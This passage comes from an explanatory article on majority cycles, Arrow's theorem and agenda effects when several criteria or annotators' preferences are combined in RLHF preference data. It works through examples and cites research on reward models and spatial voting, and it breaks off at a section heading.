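# Majority cycles and agenda effects when several criteria are combined in human preference data for AI

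## What is combined when responses are judged on several criteria?

Developers improve AI language models partly by collecting preference data, which records which of two responses to a prompt someone judged better. The person who makes this judgment is an annotator, and an AI model that does the same job is an AI judge. The responses can differ on several criteria at once. For example, one may be more helpful, while the other is more honest but twice as long. To reach a single verdict, somebody has to combine the criteria, whether by weighing them, ranking them by importance, or counting how many favour each response.

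A known defect of counting criteria is that response A can win against B on most of them, B against C, and C against A. This is a majority cycle, also called a Condorcet cycle after the Marquis de Condorcet, who described the pattern for elections in 1785. When a cycle leaves no response that is best by majority, the order in which someone compares the responses, or the choice of which pairs to compare, can decide which one wins. The same can happen when the votes come from annotators instead of criteria.

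### From comparisons to a trained model

The main use of preference data is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect preference data and use them to train a reward model, which gives any response a single score. Finally, they score the language model's responses with the reward model and adjust the language model towards responses that score well.

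RLHF is now one part of a longer training process. Lambert places it between instruction fine-tuning, which teaches a model the question-and-answer format, and a newer kind of reinforcement learning for tasks where a program can verify the answer. RLHF is now used largely for style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify". These have no answer key, so training relies on comparisons between responses.

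*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one such collection, made at the chip company NVIDIA, with about 40,000 samples, each containing two responses from two different models. Three to five annotators independently judged each sample on a scale from "Response 1 is much better" to "Response 2 is much better", with no middle option, and wrote a sentence or two of justification. They could also mark both responses as invalid, which removed the sample. The researchers kept the three judgements closest to one another, dropped the sample if even those differed by more than two points, and otherwise rounded their average. If the result was zero, they published the sample but did not train a reward model on it.

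To get from such records to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, under which the chance that someone prefers X to Y depends only on the difference between their scores r(X) and r(Y):

P(X preferred to Y) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(X) − r(Y)))

Two responses with equal scores are equally likely to be chosen. A one-point lead gives a response a 73% chance of being chosen, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of log(1 + e^−d), where d is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The penalty is about 0.13 when the chosen response leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two, so comparisons where the rejected response scores higher have the most influence on each adjustment.

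The last step uses the scores to change the model's behaviour. In *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) survey the procedure using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences add up to collective decisions. In their standard formulation, the developer maximises the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The ideal solution gives each response a new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is its reward and β sets how strongly training favours higher rewards. With β at 10, a lead of half a point multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring response by e^5, about 148. Halpern and colleagues conclude that an error in combining judgements may look minor in the reward model and still become large in the trained model.

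### Two places where votes are combined

In *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) ask, among other questions about RLHF, which criteria the judges use and how developers combine the judges' verdicts. Each judge first combines the criteria into a judgement, and developers then combine the judgements of several people. These two steps are easy to confuse because both produce the same kind of record, "X is better than Y".

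When annotators give a single overall judgement, they combine the criteria themselves, mostly unobserved. NVIDIA's guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference tell them how to do this. Annotators rate each response on correctness, coherence, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness. Their preference should then depend first on overall helpfulness, then on correctness, then on coherence. Length and complexity normally count only when everything else is tied. This is not a majority vote among criteria, and NVIDIA warns against tallying errors even within one criterion. In its example, about the Euro 2024 football final, one response has the right winner but the wrong date and city, and the other has only the winner wrong. The first response ranks higher because the user mainly wanted to know who won.

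However, the first item on that list, overall helpfulness, is itself a summary of the other criteria, so an annotator who rates it must again weigh them without a formula.

Researchers sometimes combine criteria by counting how many favor each option. For one of its datasets, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) used several reward models, each tuned to a different objective. It counted each model's higher-scored response as a vote and used the share of votes as the preference for that pair. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) does much the same with performance metrics when it compares whole AI models. Counting is attractive because it requires knowing only which option is better on each criterion, so nobody has to decide how much brevity is worth a given loss of honesty.

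*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes majority vote as the standard way to merge several annotators' labels before training a reward model. The paper also examines the individual labels in two datasets, MultiPref and the earlier HelpSteer2 from NVIDIA, to see what merging hides. Excluding pairs on which everyone was indifferent or had only a slight preference, annotators disagreed about which response was better in about 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. In samples of these disagreements, verbosity was a cause in 38% of the MultiPref cases and 44% of the HelpSteer2 cases. Most disagreements reflected differences of taste or unclear prompts, not annotators' mistakes.

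Two annotators may agree that one response is more complete and the other is shorter, but still vote for different responses because one of them cares more about length. Combining the annotators' votes therefore also indirectly decides how much each criterion counts.

### What a dataset keeps

If the dataset keeps only one overall label, nobody can later recover the criteria behind it. "A is better than B" may mean that A was better on every criterion, on two out of three, or on the one the annotator cared about. Taking a majority vote across annotators loses more information, since votes of 4–0 and 3–1 produce the same label. Halpern and colleagues report that many prominent deployments reduce the votes in this way and disregard the split as noise.

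Other datasets record a separate judgment for each criterion. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes two of them. PKU-SafeRLHF has 83,000 entries that are annotated separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and in UltraFeedback, GPT-4 judged responses on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. In the data behind *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators rated each of two responses from 1 to 5 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then gave an overall preference between them.

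MultiPref is the most useful of these for this question because it keeps the individual votes on each criterion as well as the overall votes. Two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair on helpfulness, truthfulness, harmlessness and overall preference, giving sixteen verdicts per pair. *ResponseRank* (2025) explains that the official label is a majority vote over the four overall preferences.

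A cycle can appear only when annotators compare at least three responses to the same prompt, each with the others, so even sixteen verdicts on one pair cannot show one. MultiPref has 10,461 pairs for 5,323 prompts, or about two pairs per prompt on average. If a prompt has only two responses, no cycle can appear in the data, even if the annotators' preferences would have formed one with a third response.

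### The majority relation and its cycles

The criteria, or the annotators, can be treated as voters. Option A beats option B by majority when more voters favour A over B than B over A, and the majority relation is the full list of which option beats which. The relation is transitive if, whenever A beats B and B beats C, A also beats C. For example, "taller than" is transitive, but "wins against" among football teams is not.

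"Best" can be defined in two ways. A maximal element is an option that no other option beats. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option; for responses, *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines it as a response preferred to each alternative with probability above one half. The two definitions are equivalent when there are no ties. If two responses tie with each other and beat all the rest, however, both are maximal but neither is a Condorcet winner.

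A majority cycle is a sequence of responses in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. A cycle makes the majority relation intransitive, but there can still be a Condorcet winner, because a response outside the cycle might beat every response in it. If the cycle contains all the responses, each is beaten by another, so none is maximal.

Suppose someone asks a language model how to get over jet lag. Response A gives a clear, practical plan but presents weak evidence as certain. Response B gives most of the same plan and is the longest because it is careful about how good the evidence is. Response C is two sentences of sound but thin advice, with less about the evidence than B. The three criteria rank them as follows.

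| Criterion | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A | B | C |
| Honesty | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Each row is a perfectly consistent ranking. Now compare the responses two at a time and let each criterion cast one vote.

| Comparison | Helpfulness | Honesty | Brevity | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | A | B | A | A beats B, 2 to 1 |
| B against C | B | B | C | B beats C, 2 to 1 |
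| C against A | A | C | C | C beats A, 2 to 1 |

So A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, which leaves no maximal element and no Condorcet winner. This differs from an ordinary three-way tie because every pair has a clear result. More careful measurement would not remove the cycle, since the criteria in the table are already assumed to be measured without error. The rankings also give no other basis for choosing a winner, because each response is first once, second once and third once.

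The same cycle can arise with people in place of criteria. If one annotator cares only about helpfulness, another only about honesty and a third only about brevity, their majority vote produces the same cycle. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) uses a case of this kind, with three types of annotator who each have a consistent ranking but whose combined preferences are cyclic. That cycle depends on disagreement between people, whereas a cycle across criteria can occur even when all the annotators agree. If three annotators agree about every entry in the first table and each goes by the majority of criteria, all three will judge A better than B, B better than C and C better than A, and adding more annotators like them will not remove the cycle.

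A majority cycle can also occur without the perfect symmetry of the example. Conitzer and colleagues give a case with 23 voters in which A beats B by 12 to 11, B beats C by 13 to 10, and C beats A by 15 to 8. Three well-known voting methods produce three different winners from the same rankings.

A developer has to resolve the cycle somehow, because training needs a direction in which to push the model. A reward model's scores are numbers, so they always put the responses in order, possibly with ties. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that this is also true of reward models with several criteria, as long as they end by adding the criteria up into one score. Any rule that must choose a single response has to overrule one of the three majorities in the example, and which one it overrules may have little to do with the responses themselves. It may depend on which pairs happen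 to be in the dataset, since *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* shows that the fitted scores are sensitive to that selection. It may also depend on the order of comparison, because if losers drop out, the response that sits out the first round wins. Anyone who ranks AI systems also has to put some system first, and *Beyond Arrow* found cycles among systems too when metrics were the voters.

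## When does a majority of criteria leave no best response?

Whether a majority cycle leaves a developer without a best response depends on where the cycle falls among the responses. We can work this out by again treating the criteria as voters and assuming, for now, that none of them ranks two responses equally. In *Theory Choice and Social Choice*, the philosopher Okasha took the same approach to science and found that choosing between theories by several criteria is formally identical to a standard social choice problem. Results about elections therefore apply to criteria that supply only rankings.

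### Cycles at the top and cycles further down

In the simplest case, the majority relation is transitive and ranks every response. This would be true of the jet-lag example if honesty ranked the responses B, A, C instead of B, C, A. Then A would beat both B and C, and B would beat C, so there would be no cycle.

Now keep the original cycle and add a fourth response, D, which comes either second or third on every criterion.

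| Criterion | D always second | D always third |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | A, D, B, C | A, B, D, C |
| Honesty | B, D, C, A | B, C, D, A |
| Brevity | C, D, A, B | C, A, D, B |

When D ranks second on every criterion, it beats each of the other responses by 2 to 1, so it is the Condorcet winner even though it never comes first. A, B and C still form a cycle below it, which matters to a developer who wants a full ranking but not to one who needs only a single response. When D ranks third on every criterion, it loses to each of the others by 2 to 1. The cycle is now at the top, so every response loses to some other response.

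Miller (2015), in *Complexities of Majority Voting*, uses both patterns to explain the top cycle, the smallest group of responses whose members each beat every response outside it. If there is a Condorcet winner, it is the only member. If there is none, and no pair ties, the top cycle has at least three members, which can be arranged in a circle so that each beats the next by a majority. When D is always third, the top cycle is A, B and C.

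A response can be in the top cycle even if another response is better on every criterion. Suppose helpfulness ranks four responses A, B, C, D, honesty ranks them B, C, D, A, and brevity ranks them C, D, A, B. A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, so the top cycle contains all four, although C is better than D on every criterion. Miller describes a narrower group, the uncovered set, which excludes a response if some other response beats it and everything it beats. This excludes D, because C beats both D and A, the only response that D beats.

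### How large the majorities in a cycle can be

A cycle of k responses has k links, one for each majority win. Each criterion's ranking can agree with at most k − 1 of these links, because agreeing with all k would place the first response above itself. So n criteria can give at most n(k − 1) votes across the k links, and the average link is supported by at most (k − 1)/k of the criteria. For three responses this limit is two-thirds, the support each link has in the jet-lag example.

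Each link in a three-response cycle also needs a majority. The next table compares the votes needed for the cycle with the votes available from the rankings.

| Number of criteria | Votes needed per link | Votes needed for three links | Most votes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 9 | 10 |
| 6 | 4 | 12 | 12 |

Two criteria can never produce a cycle, because a majority of two requires both to agree. Four criteria cannot produce a cycle of three responses. Each of the cycle's three pairwise wins would need at least three votes, for a total of nine, but each criterion can support at most two of those wins, for a total of eight. At least one of the three responses is therefore always unbeaten.

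*Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (Elkind, Lackner and Peters, 2022) gives an example with an unbeaten option but no Condorcet winner. The same thing happens in the jet-lag question if the developer adds a fourth criterion, clarity, that ranks the responses A, B, C. A beats B and B beats C, both by 3 to 1, but C and A tie at 2 to 2. A is therefore a maximal element, though not a Condorcet winner. If the developer drops clarity, the cycle returns. Whether there is an unbeaten response can thus depend on which criteria the developer decided to record.

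Four criteria can still produce a cycle of four responses. If they rank the responses ABCD, BCDA, CDAB and DABC, then A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each by 3 to 1. A majority on each of the four links takes three votes, or twelve in total, and four rankings can supply exactly twelve because each can support at most three links. A ties with C, and B ties with D, so the cycle contains no shorter one. Miller notes that without ties, a cycle of any length contains a cycle of three.

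For four criteria to rule out three-response cycles, each criterion must also rank the responses without ties. If all three jet-lag responses were equally clear, the other three criteria would still split 2 to 1 on every pair, and the cycle would remain.

With five or more criteria, three-response cycles are possible again, and with enough criteria the majority relation can take any form. Miller explains McGarvey's 1953 proof of this. McGarvey starts with any pattern of wins and losses. For each pair of responses, he adds two criteria that agree on the desired winner of that pair and disagree about every other pair. These two criteria decide their own pair and cancel out on all the others, so all the criteria together produce the chosen pattern.

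The counting argument also shows that a developer could rule out cycles of k or fewer responses by requiring more than (k − 1)/k of the criteria to favour X before X beats Y. The links in such a cycle would then need more votes than the rankings can supply. The required share is more than two-thirds for three responses, more than three-quarters for four and more than 90% for ten. A lower threshold would not always prevent cycles. If ten criteria rank ten responses in the same circular order, each starting from a different response, every response in the resulting cycle beats the next by 9 to 1.

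However, a high threshold leaves many pairs undecided. In the jet-lag example, no response has the support of more than two-thirds of the criteria against another. The threshold removes the cycle but leaves all three responses unbeaten, so the developer still has no way to choose.

### Arrow's theorem for criteria

Majority comparison is only one way to combine rankings, so a developer might look for a better one. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that every method has to give something up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five conditions, which read as follows when the voters are criteria:

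- Unrestricted domain: the method gives a result for every possible combination of rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking, possibly with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every criterion favours X over Y, so does the result.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no single criterion whose strict preferences the result always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the result for X and Y depends only on how the criteria rank X and Y.

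If there are at least three responses and at least two criteria, no method satisfies all five conditions. Majority comparison satisfies every condition except social ordering. It accepts any rankings, follows unanimous ones, has no dictator and compares each pair without using the other responses, but the jet-lag example shows that the result may not be a ranking.

A strict order of priority among criteria always gives a ranking, but it breaks Arrow's condition against dictatorship, because the other criteria count only when responses tie on the first. NVIDIA's instruction to its annotators to look first at overall helpfulness is an example.

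Averaging each response's ranks also guarantees a ranking, but it violates independence. Suppose A ranks above B on two criteria and below B on a third. If these are the only two responses, A has the better average. Adding C and D could make the rankings ABCD, ABCD and BCDA. A's ranks would then add up to 6 and B's to 5, so B would have the better average, even though the order of A and B is unchanged on every criterion and both new responses rank below B on all three.

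Relaxing social ordering also helps little. One could require only strict preferences to be transitive and allow ties that are not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Allan Gibbard proved that if the other conditions stay in place, this leaves only methods in which each criterion in some group has a veto. The result favours X over Y when every criterion in the group does, and never when any of them favours Y over X.

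An obvious objection is that criteria differ from people. Arrow worked only with rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's satisfaction to another's. A developer, however, can count the words or false claims in a response and decide how many extra words are acceptable to avoid one false claim. The economist Amartya Sen extended Arrow's framework to include this kind of information. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, he took Arrow's theorem to show that rankings alone are not enough for satisfactory choices. If all criteria share a scale, adding up the scores always produces a ranking. This is consistent with Arrow's theorem because the method uses more than rankings.

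The objection is correct, but it only helps if the scale really is common. Suppose the jet-lag responses receive these scores out of ten.

| Criterion | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 9 | 8 | 3 |
| Honesty | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Brevity | 6 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 17 | 22 | 21 |

B wins. If brevity counts double, the totals become 23, 27 and 31, and C wins, even though each criterion ranks the responses as before. So besides scoring each criterion, somebody must decide how many points of honesty a point of brevity is worth. The weights in a weighted score set this rate. A dataset that records only which response was better on each criterion has no information about it, and Arrow's theorem applies in full.

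### Conditions that exclude cycles

Another way around the theorem is to question whether a method must handle every combination of rankings. *Beyond Arrow* argues that this demand is unreasonable when the voters are performance metrics, because metrics have known relationships with one another. If the rankings always follow certain patterns, majority comparison can satisfy all the remaining conditions.

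Miller gives a simple test for three responses and an odd number of criteria. The six possible rankings form two circles, one made up of ABC, BCA and CAB and the other of ACB, CBA and BAC. A cycle can occur only if all three rankings from the same circle are present. If some response never comes first, never comes second or never comes last, each circle is missing at least one ranking, so no cycle can occur.

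Single-peaked rankings are the best-known case. Rankings are single-peaked if someone can arrange the responses along a line so that each criterion ranks one response highest and the others lower the further they lie from it on either side. Among any three responses, no criterion then ranks the middle one last.

*Beyond Arrow* compares three older OpenAI models on a test about human ageing. Accuracy ranks GPT-4-1106-Preview first, GPT-4-0613 second and GPT-3.5 third, and speed ranks them in reverse. Shortness of output ranks GPT-4-0613 first, GPT-3.5 second and GPT-4-1106-Preview third. Each metric has a different favourite, but GPT-4-0613 is never last and beats each of the others by 2 to 1. With an odd number of criteria, the Condorcet winner is the favourite of the median criterion, which is the one in the middle when the criteria are lined up by their favourite points.

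Responses may not often fit on one line. A line from short to long may suit criteria that depend on length, but responses also differ in tone, accuracy and caution. Miller points out, as do Elkind and colleagues, that preferences of this kind no longer rule out cycles when there are two or more dimensions.

Rankings are group-separable if every set of three or more responses can be split into two groups so that each criterion ranks one group entirely above the other. The criteria may disagree about which group is on top. For example, let P and Q be two detailed plans for avoiding jet lag and R a one-line tip. Helpfulness ranks them P, Q, R. Honesty ranks them R, Q, P, because the tip claims very little, and brevity ranks them R, P, Q. No criterion places R between the two plans, so the plans form one group and R the other. The majority ranking is R, P, Q, with each comparison decided 2 to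 1. These rankings are not single-peaked, since each response comes last on one criterion.

Both conditions guarantee a full ranking only when the number of criteria is odd. With an even number, Elkind and colleagues show that at least one response is still unbeaten, but ties can prevent a ranking. Suppose one of two criteria ranks the responses B, A, C and the other A, C, B. Then B ties with both A and C, even though A beats C on both criteria. No ranking can express these results, even one that allows ties, although they contain no cycle.

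*Beyond Arrow* gives a proof for the near-agreement condition, which requires that any two criteria disagree about at most one pair of responses. It does not require an odd number of criteria. For instance, correctness and coherence might both rank four responses A, B, C, D, while helpfulness ranks them A, C, B, D. All disagreements must concern the same pair, because if one criterion swapped A and B and another swapped C and D, those two criteria would disagree about two pairs. Only one comparison is therefore in doubt, it is between neighbours, and whichever way it goes, the result is still a ranking. The condition cannot be loosened to allow disagreement about two pairs, because any two criteria in the jet-lag example disagree about exactly two pairs, and a cycle results.

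None of these conditions is necessary for a ranking. Suppose two more criteria join the three in the jet-lag example, and both rank the responses C, B, A. This is the reverse of the helpfulness ranking, so one of the new criteria cancels out helpfulness on every pair. The remaining rankings, BCA, CAB and CBA, give a majority ranking of C, B, A, even though the three rankings that caused the cycle are still among the five. A developer who finds that the conditions fail should therefore check the majority relation directly. In *Beyond Arrow*'s comparison of seven classifiers on 80 datasets, only 4 datasets satisfied any of the conditions, yet 40 had a full ranking and another 21 had a Condorcet winner.

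### How likely a cycle is

If the rankings are independent and every ranking is equally likely, three criteria produce a cycle among three responses with a chance of 1 in 18, or about 5.6%. Each criterion can rank responses A, B and C in six ways, which gives 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only when the three criteria hold the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB, or the rankings ACB, CBA and BAC. Each set can be assigned to the criteria in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations are cyclic. Miller reports that the chance rises to about 8% with 11 criteria and approaches 8.8% as more are added.

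Adding responses raises the chance of having no best response more than adding criteria does. With a very large number of criteria, the chance that there is no Condorcet winner is about 50% for 11 responses and 85% for 50, and it approaches certainty as more responses are added. A full ranking becomes unlikely even sooner. In the random baseline for three criteria in *Beyond Arrow*, majority comparison ranked all the options in 94% of cases with three options, 68% with five and 14% with nine. Single-peakedness declines faster still, occurring by chance in 78% of cases with three options, 11% with five and about 0.004% with nine. Finding it among three responses is therefore weak evidence that the criteria have any real structure.

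Real criteria are seldom independent, so these figures do not predict how they will behave. Criteria that measure similar things tend to agree, which makes cycles rarer. Miller calls random rankings "in effect a worst-case analysis" and adds that even a slight tendency towards single-peakedness greatly reduces the risk. *Beyond Arrow* found an effect in the same direction. The majority relation was transitive in every case for three accuracy metrics, but in only 81% of cases for one accuracy metric and two efficiency metrics.

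If helpfulness ranks the responses A, B, C and brevity ranks them C, B, A, the two cancel out and a third criterion decides the whole ranking. Opposition between two criteria therefore does not create a cycle by itself. Cycles become much more likely when three or more criteria each favour a larger share of a fixed total. Suppose each response has ten sentences, and each criterion favours the response that devotes more sentences to it. The numbers below are from Miller's example of dividing a good among three voters.

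| Response | Practical steps | Evidence | Safety warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Q | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| R | 2 | 5 | 3 |

Q beats P on steps and evidence, R beats Q on evidence and warnings, and P beats R on steps and warnings. Such cycles are unavoidable if the budget can be divided finely enough. Miller shows that whenever one division beats another, a third beats the winner and loses to the loser. Every division loses to one that takes something from one criterion and shares it between the other two.

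A known pattern in the rankings can therefore make a best response less likely than random rankings would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of people dividing a pie, each caring only about their own slice, to show that a method need not handle every combination of preferences. Majority comparison is less likely to find a best option in this restricted case than when the rankings have no pattern. A strict length limit could create a similar conflict between criteria, since each sentence used for evidence leaves less room for practical steps or warnings.

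## What happens when annotators want different mixtures of attributes?

In the jet-lag example, each annotator in the cycle cared about a single criterion. Cycles can also arise when annotators all care about the same attributes, such as length and caution, but want different amounts of them. Few people want a one-line or ten-page answer, and most want to hear about serious risks but not every conceivable one. Within those limits, they disagree about how much length and caution is right.

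The ideal-point model describes annotators who want different mixtures of attributes. Each attribute is a dimension, each response is a point in the space, and each annotator has an ideal point and prefers whichever of two responses is nearer to it. The model comes from the psychologist Clyde Coombs, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) notes that political scientists have long used it. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) applies it to comparisons of AI outputs. It treats each person's ideal as a weighted mixture of a few prototypes shared by the whole population, and learns both the prototypes and the weights from people's choices.

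The usual alternative is to fit one reward model to everybody and treat disagreement as noise. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) points out that even if one type of model can explain each individual's choices, it may be unable to explain the population's. A majority cycle is an extreme case of this.

### One attribute

Suppose only length matters, and one annotator wants 100 words, another 200 and a third 500. A 200-word response beats any shorter one because the annotators who want 200 and 500 words prefer it. It also beats any longer one because those who want 100 and 200 words prefer it. It is therefore the Condorcet winner.

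This is the single-peaked case again, in which the median favourite wins, as Duncan Black proved in 1948. *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* (2024) explains that if no response matches the median voter's ideal, the closest one wins. With a median ideal of 200 words, a 240-word response would beat a 150-word one. Making an extreme preference more extreme doesn't change the result, so if the third annotator wanted 2,000 words instead of 500, the 200-word response would still win.

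### Two attributes

Caution now matters as well as length. Ana's ideal is (0, 0), Ben's is (4, 0) and Cara's is (2, 3), where the first number is length and the second is caution. Both are measured from Ana's ideal, so a negative number means less than she wants. The table gives the distance from each annotator's ideal to each of three possible responses.

| Response | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
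| (2, 1) | 2.24 | 2.24 | 2.00 |
| (2, 0) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| (0.62, 0.92) | 1.11 | 3.50 | 2.50 |

Ana and Ben are nearer to (2, 0) than to (2, 1), so (2, 0) beats (2, 1). But (2, 0) loses to (0.62, 0.92), which Ana and Cara prefer. Ben and Cara prefer (2, 1) to (0.62, 0.92), which completes the cycle.

The median length is 2 and the median caution is 0, so taking the median of each attribute separately gives the response (2, 0). It beats every response that differs from it only in length or only in caution, but it loses to (0.62, 0.92), which differs in both. A developer who asked about length and caution in separate comparisons would therefore miss the cycle.

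Every other response can also be defeated. If a response lies off the line through Ana's and Ben's ideals, moving it straight towards that line brings it closer to both ideals, so a majority prefers the moved response. The same is true of the lines through the other two pairs of ideals. An undefeated response would therefore have to lie on all three lines, but no point does, because the three ideals form a triangle.

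For larger groups, the test uses median lines, which have no more than half of the annotators' ideals on either side. A point is unbeaten if and only if every median line passes through it. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives this rule, which goes back to Charles Plott's 1967 work. If the number of annotators is odd and their ideals all differ, one annotator's ideal must be at the unbeaten point, and the others must form pairs in exactly opposite directions from it.

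Five annotators with ideals at (2, 1), (0, 0), (4, 2), (2, 3) and (2, −1) meet this condition. The second and third ideals lie in opposite directions from (2, 1), and so do the last two, so (2, 1) beats every other response. If the first annotator's ideal moves to (2.1, 1), the condition fails and every response loses to some other response.

Even with many annotators, a point can be unbeaten only if preferences are symmetric around it. *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions* (McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar, 1980) extended Plott's condition to a continuous distribution of voters. For a point to be unbeaten, the share of voters who want to move in any range of directions must equal the share who want to move in the opposite range. A perfectly round distribution of ideal points would satisfy this condition, but a lopsided one generally would not. *On a Class of Equilibrium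 Conditions for Majority Rule* (Kramer, 1973) concluded that such conditions are incompatible with even a modest variety of tastes.

### How a chain of votes can lead almost anywhere

Suppose Ana, Ben and Cara start with the response (2, 1), and someone keeps proposing a new response to compare with the latest winner. Each cell below gives the annotator's distance to the new response, then to the current one.

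| New response | Current response | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, −0.9) | (2, 1) | 2.19, 2.24 | 2.19, 2.24 | 3.90, 2.00 |
| (−1.5, 1.4) | (2, −0.9) | 2.05, 2.19 | 5.68, 2.19 | 3.85, 3.90 |
| (4.7, 5.5) | (−1.5, 1.4) | 7.23, 2.05 | 5.54, 5.68 | 3.68, 3.85 |

The new response wins each vote by 2 to 1. The second winner, (−1.5, 1.4), lies outside the triangle formed by the three ideals, and all three annotators prefer (0.2, 0.3) to it. All three also prefer the response they started with to the winner of the third vote.

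To find each step, the proposer chooses two annotators and reflects the current response across the line through their ideals. The mirror image is exactly as far from each ideal as the original, so a response just short of it is slightly closer to both and wins both votes. The third annotator may be much worse off, but a majority vote doesn't measure the size of that loss.

McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved that a finite chain of majority votes can lead from any point to any other. The theorem assumes that the space has at least two dimensions, that voters prefer whichever of two points is nearer their ideal and vote accordingly, and that no point is unbeaten. McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, replaced the distance assumption with a much weaker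 one, that voters have continuous utilities and no two voters' preferences coincide locally. The chain can still reach virtually any point, including points that everyone likes less than some alternative.

Norman Schofield's 1978 theorem applies when voters' utilities are differentiable. It gives conditions under which the chain can follow a continuous path, with later points beating earlier ones. Jeffrey Banks later corrected errors in some of the proofs.

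The reason the chain can go anywhere is easiest to see with the yolk, which is the smallest circle that meets every median line. For Ana, Ben and Cara it is the circle inscribed in their triangle, with its centre at (2, 1.07) and a radius r of 1.07. Every response is on the same side of at least one side of the triangle as the centre. Reflecting it in that side moves it further out. If d is its old distance from the centre, D its new distance and h its distance from the line of reflection, then

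D² = d² + 4hr

The proposer can repeat this until the current response is more than 2r further from the centre than the intended winner. Feld and colleagues show that the point closer to the centre always wins when the gap is this large, so the intended winner wins the last vote, wherever it is.

### Do the assumptions hold for responses written by a model?

The theorems require a continuous range of options. Language models come close to providing one, since a developer can ask for a response that is slightly shorter or slightly more cautious. However, some combinations of attributes are impossible, because a response cannot have a negative number of words and a very short one has no room for many warnings.

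A more important limit is that preference datasets usually contain only a few responses to each prompt. As *The Condorcet Dimension of Metric Spaces* stresses, the chain requires someone to add suitable intermediate options. If the only responses are (2, 1) and the three annotators' own ideals, then (2, 1) beats each of the others by 2 to 1 and is the Condorcet winner. These are the same annotators who produced the cycle, so whether a dataset contains one depends partly on which responses the model happened to write.

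The geometry also applies only if preferences roughly follow distance. Chen and colleagues think it is mild to assume that responses can be placed in a space, but strong to assume that ordinary distance in a model's internal representation matches human judgements of similarity. They therefore learn a transformation of the space that makes distances fit people's choices better. McKelvey's 1979 result suggests that long chains don't require an exact fit.

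It matters more whether the annotators' ideals differ in the data at all. Chen and colleagues argue that current datasets often rely on rigid rubrics, which remove differences between people. If a rubric gives every annotator the same ideal, the response nearest to it beats all the others.

Noise is another obstacle for the proposer, who depends on annotators noticing very small differences. In the first vote of the chain, Ana's and Ben's distances differ by only about 2%, and in the model that Chen and colleagues use, choices become almost random when the distances are nearly equal. Suppose the chance of choosing a response follows the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in squared distances in place of the difference in scores. Ana and Ben would then each choose (2, −0.9) over (2, 1) 55% of the time, and Cara almost never would. In a large crowd split equally among people like the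 three of them, (2, −0.9) would get only about 36% of the votes and the chain would stop. If the annotators were ten times as sensitive to the difference, it would get 58% and win.

The ideal-point model does not suit criteria on which more is always better, such as accuracy, where every annotator prefers fewer false claims. If responses differ only in accuracy, all annotators agree and there is no cycle.

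With two such criteria, annotators can disagree about how much each is worth. Suppose each annotator applies fixed weights to accuracy and clarity, and a new response is more accurate but less clear than the old one. Annotators who value accuracy enough will prefer the new response, and the rest will prefer the old one. If the number of annotators is odd, the annotator with the median weight is always in the majority, so the majority's preferences match that annotator's and cannot form a cycle.

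The problem returns with three such criteria. Suppose one annotator cares only about accuracy, another only about clarity and a third only about completeness. Starting from a response that scores (8, 8, 8), a proposer can offer (9, 9, 4), then (10, 5, 5), then (6, 6, 6). Each new response beats the previous one by 2 votes to 1, yet the last is worse than the first on every criterion. The assumption that "more is better" therefore rules out ideal points but does not always prevent long chains.

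A free proposer is the assumption least likely to hold in ordinary data collection. Feld and colleagues note that the proposer must know all the voters' preferences, and the chain also depends on putting each new option against the previous winner. When a model generates responses in advance, nobody chooses them for their ability to defeat the last winner. A developer would come closer to this role by repeatedly generating variations on the current best response, asking the same annotators to compare them and keeping the majority's choice. The developer would still need a target and enough knowledge of the annotators to steer towards it.

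### Why outcomes may stay near the centre

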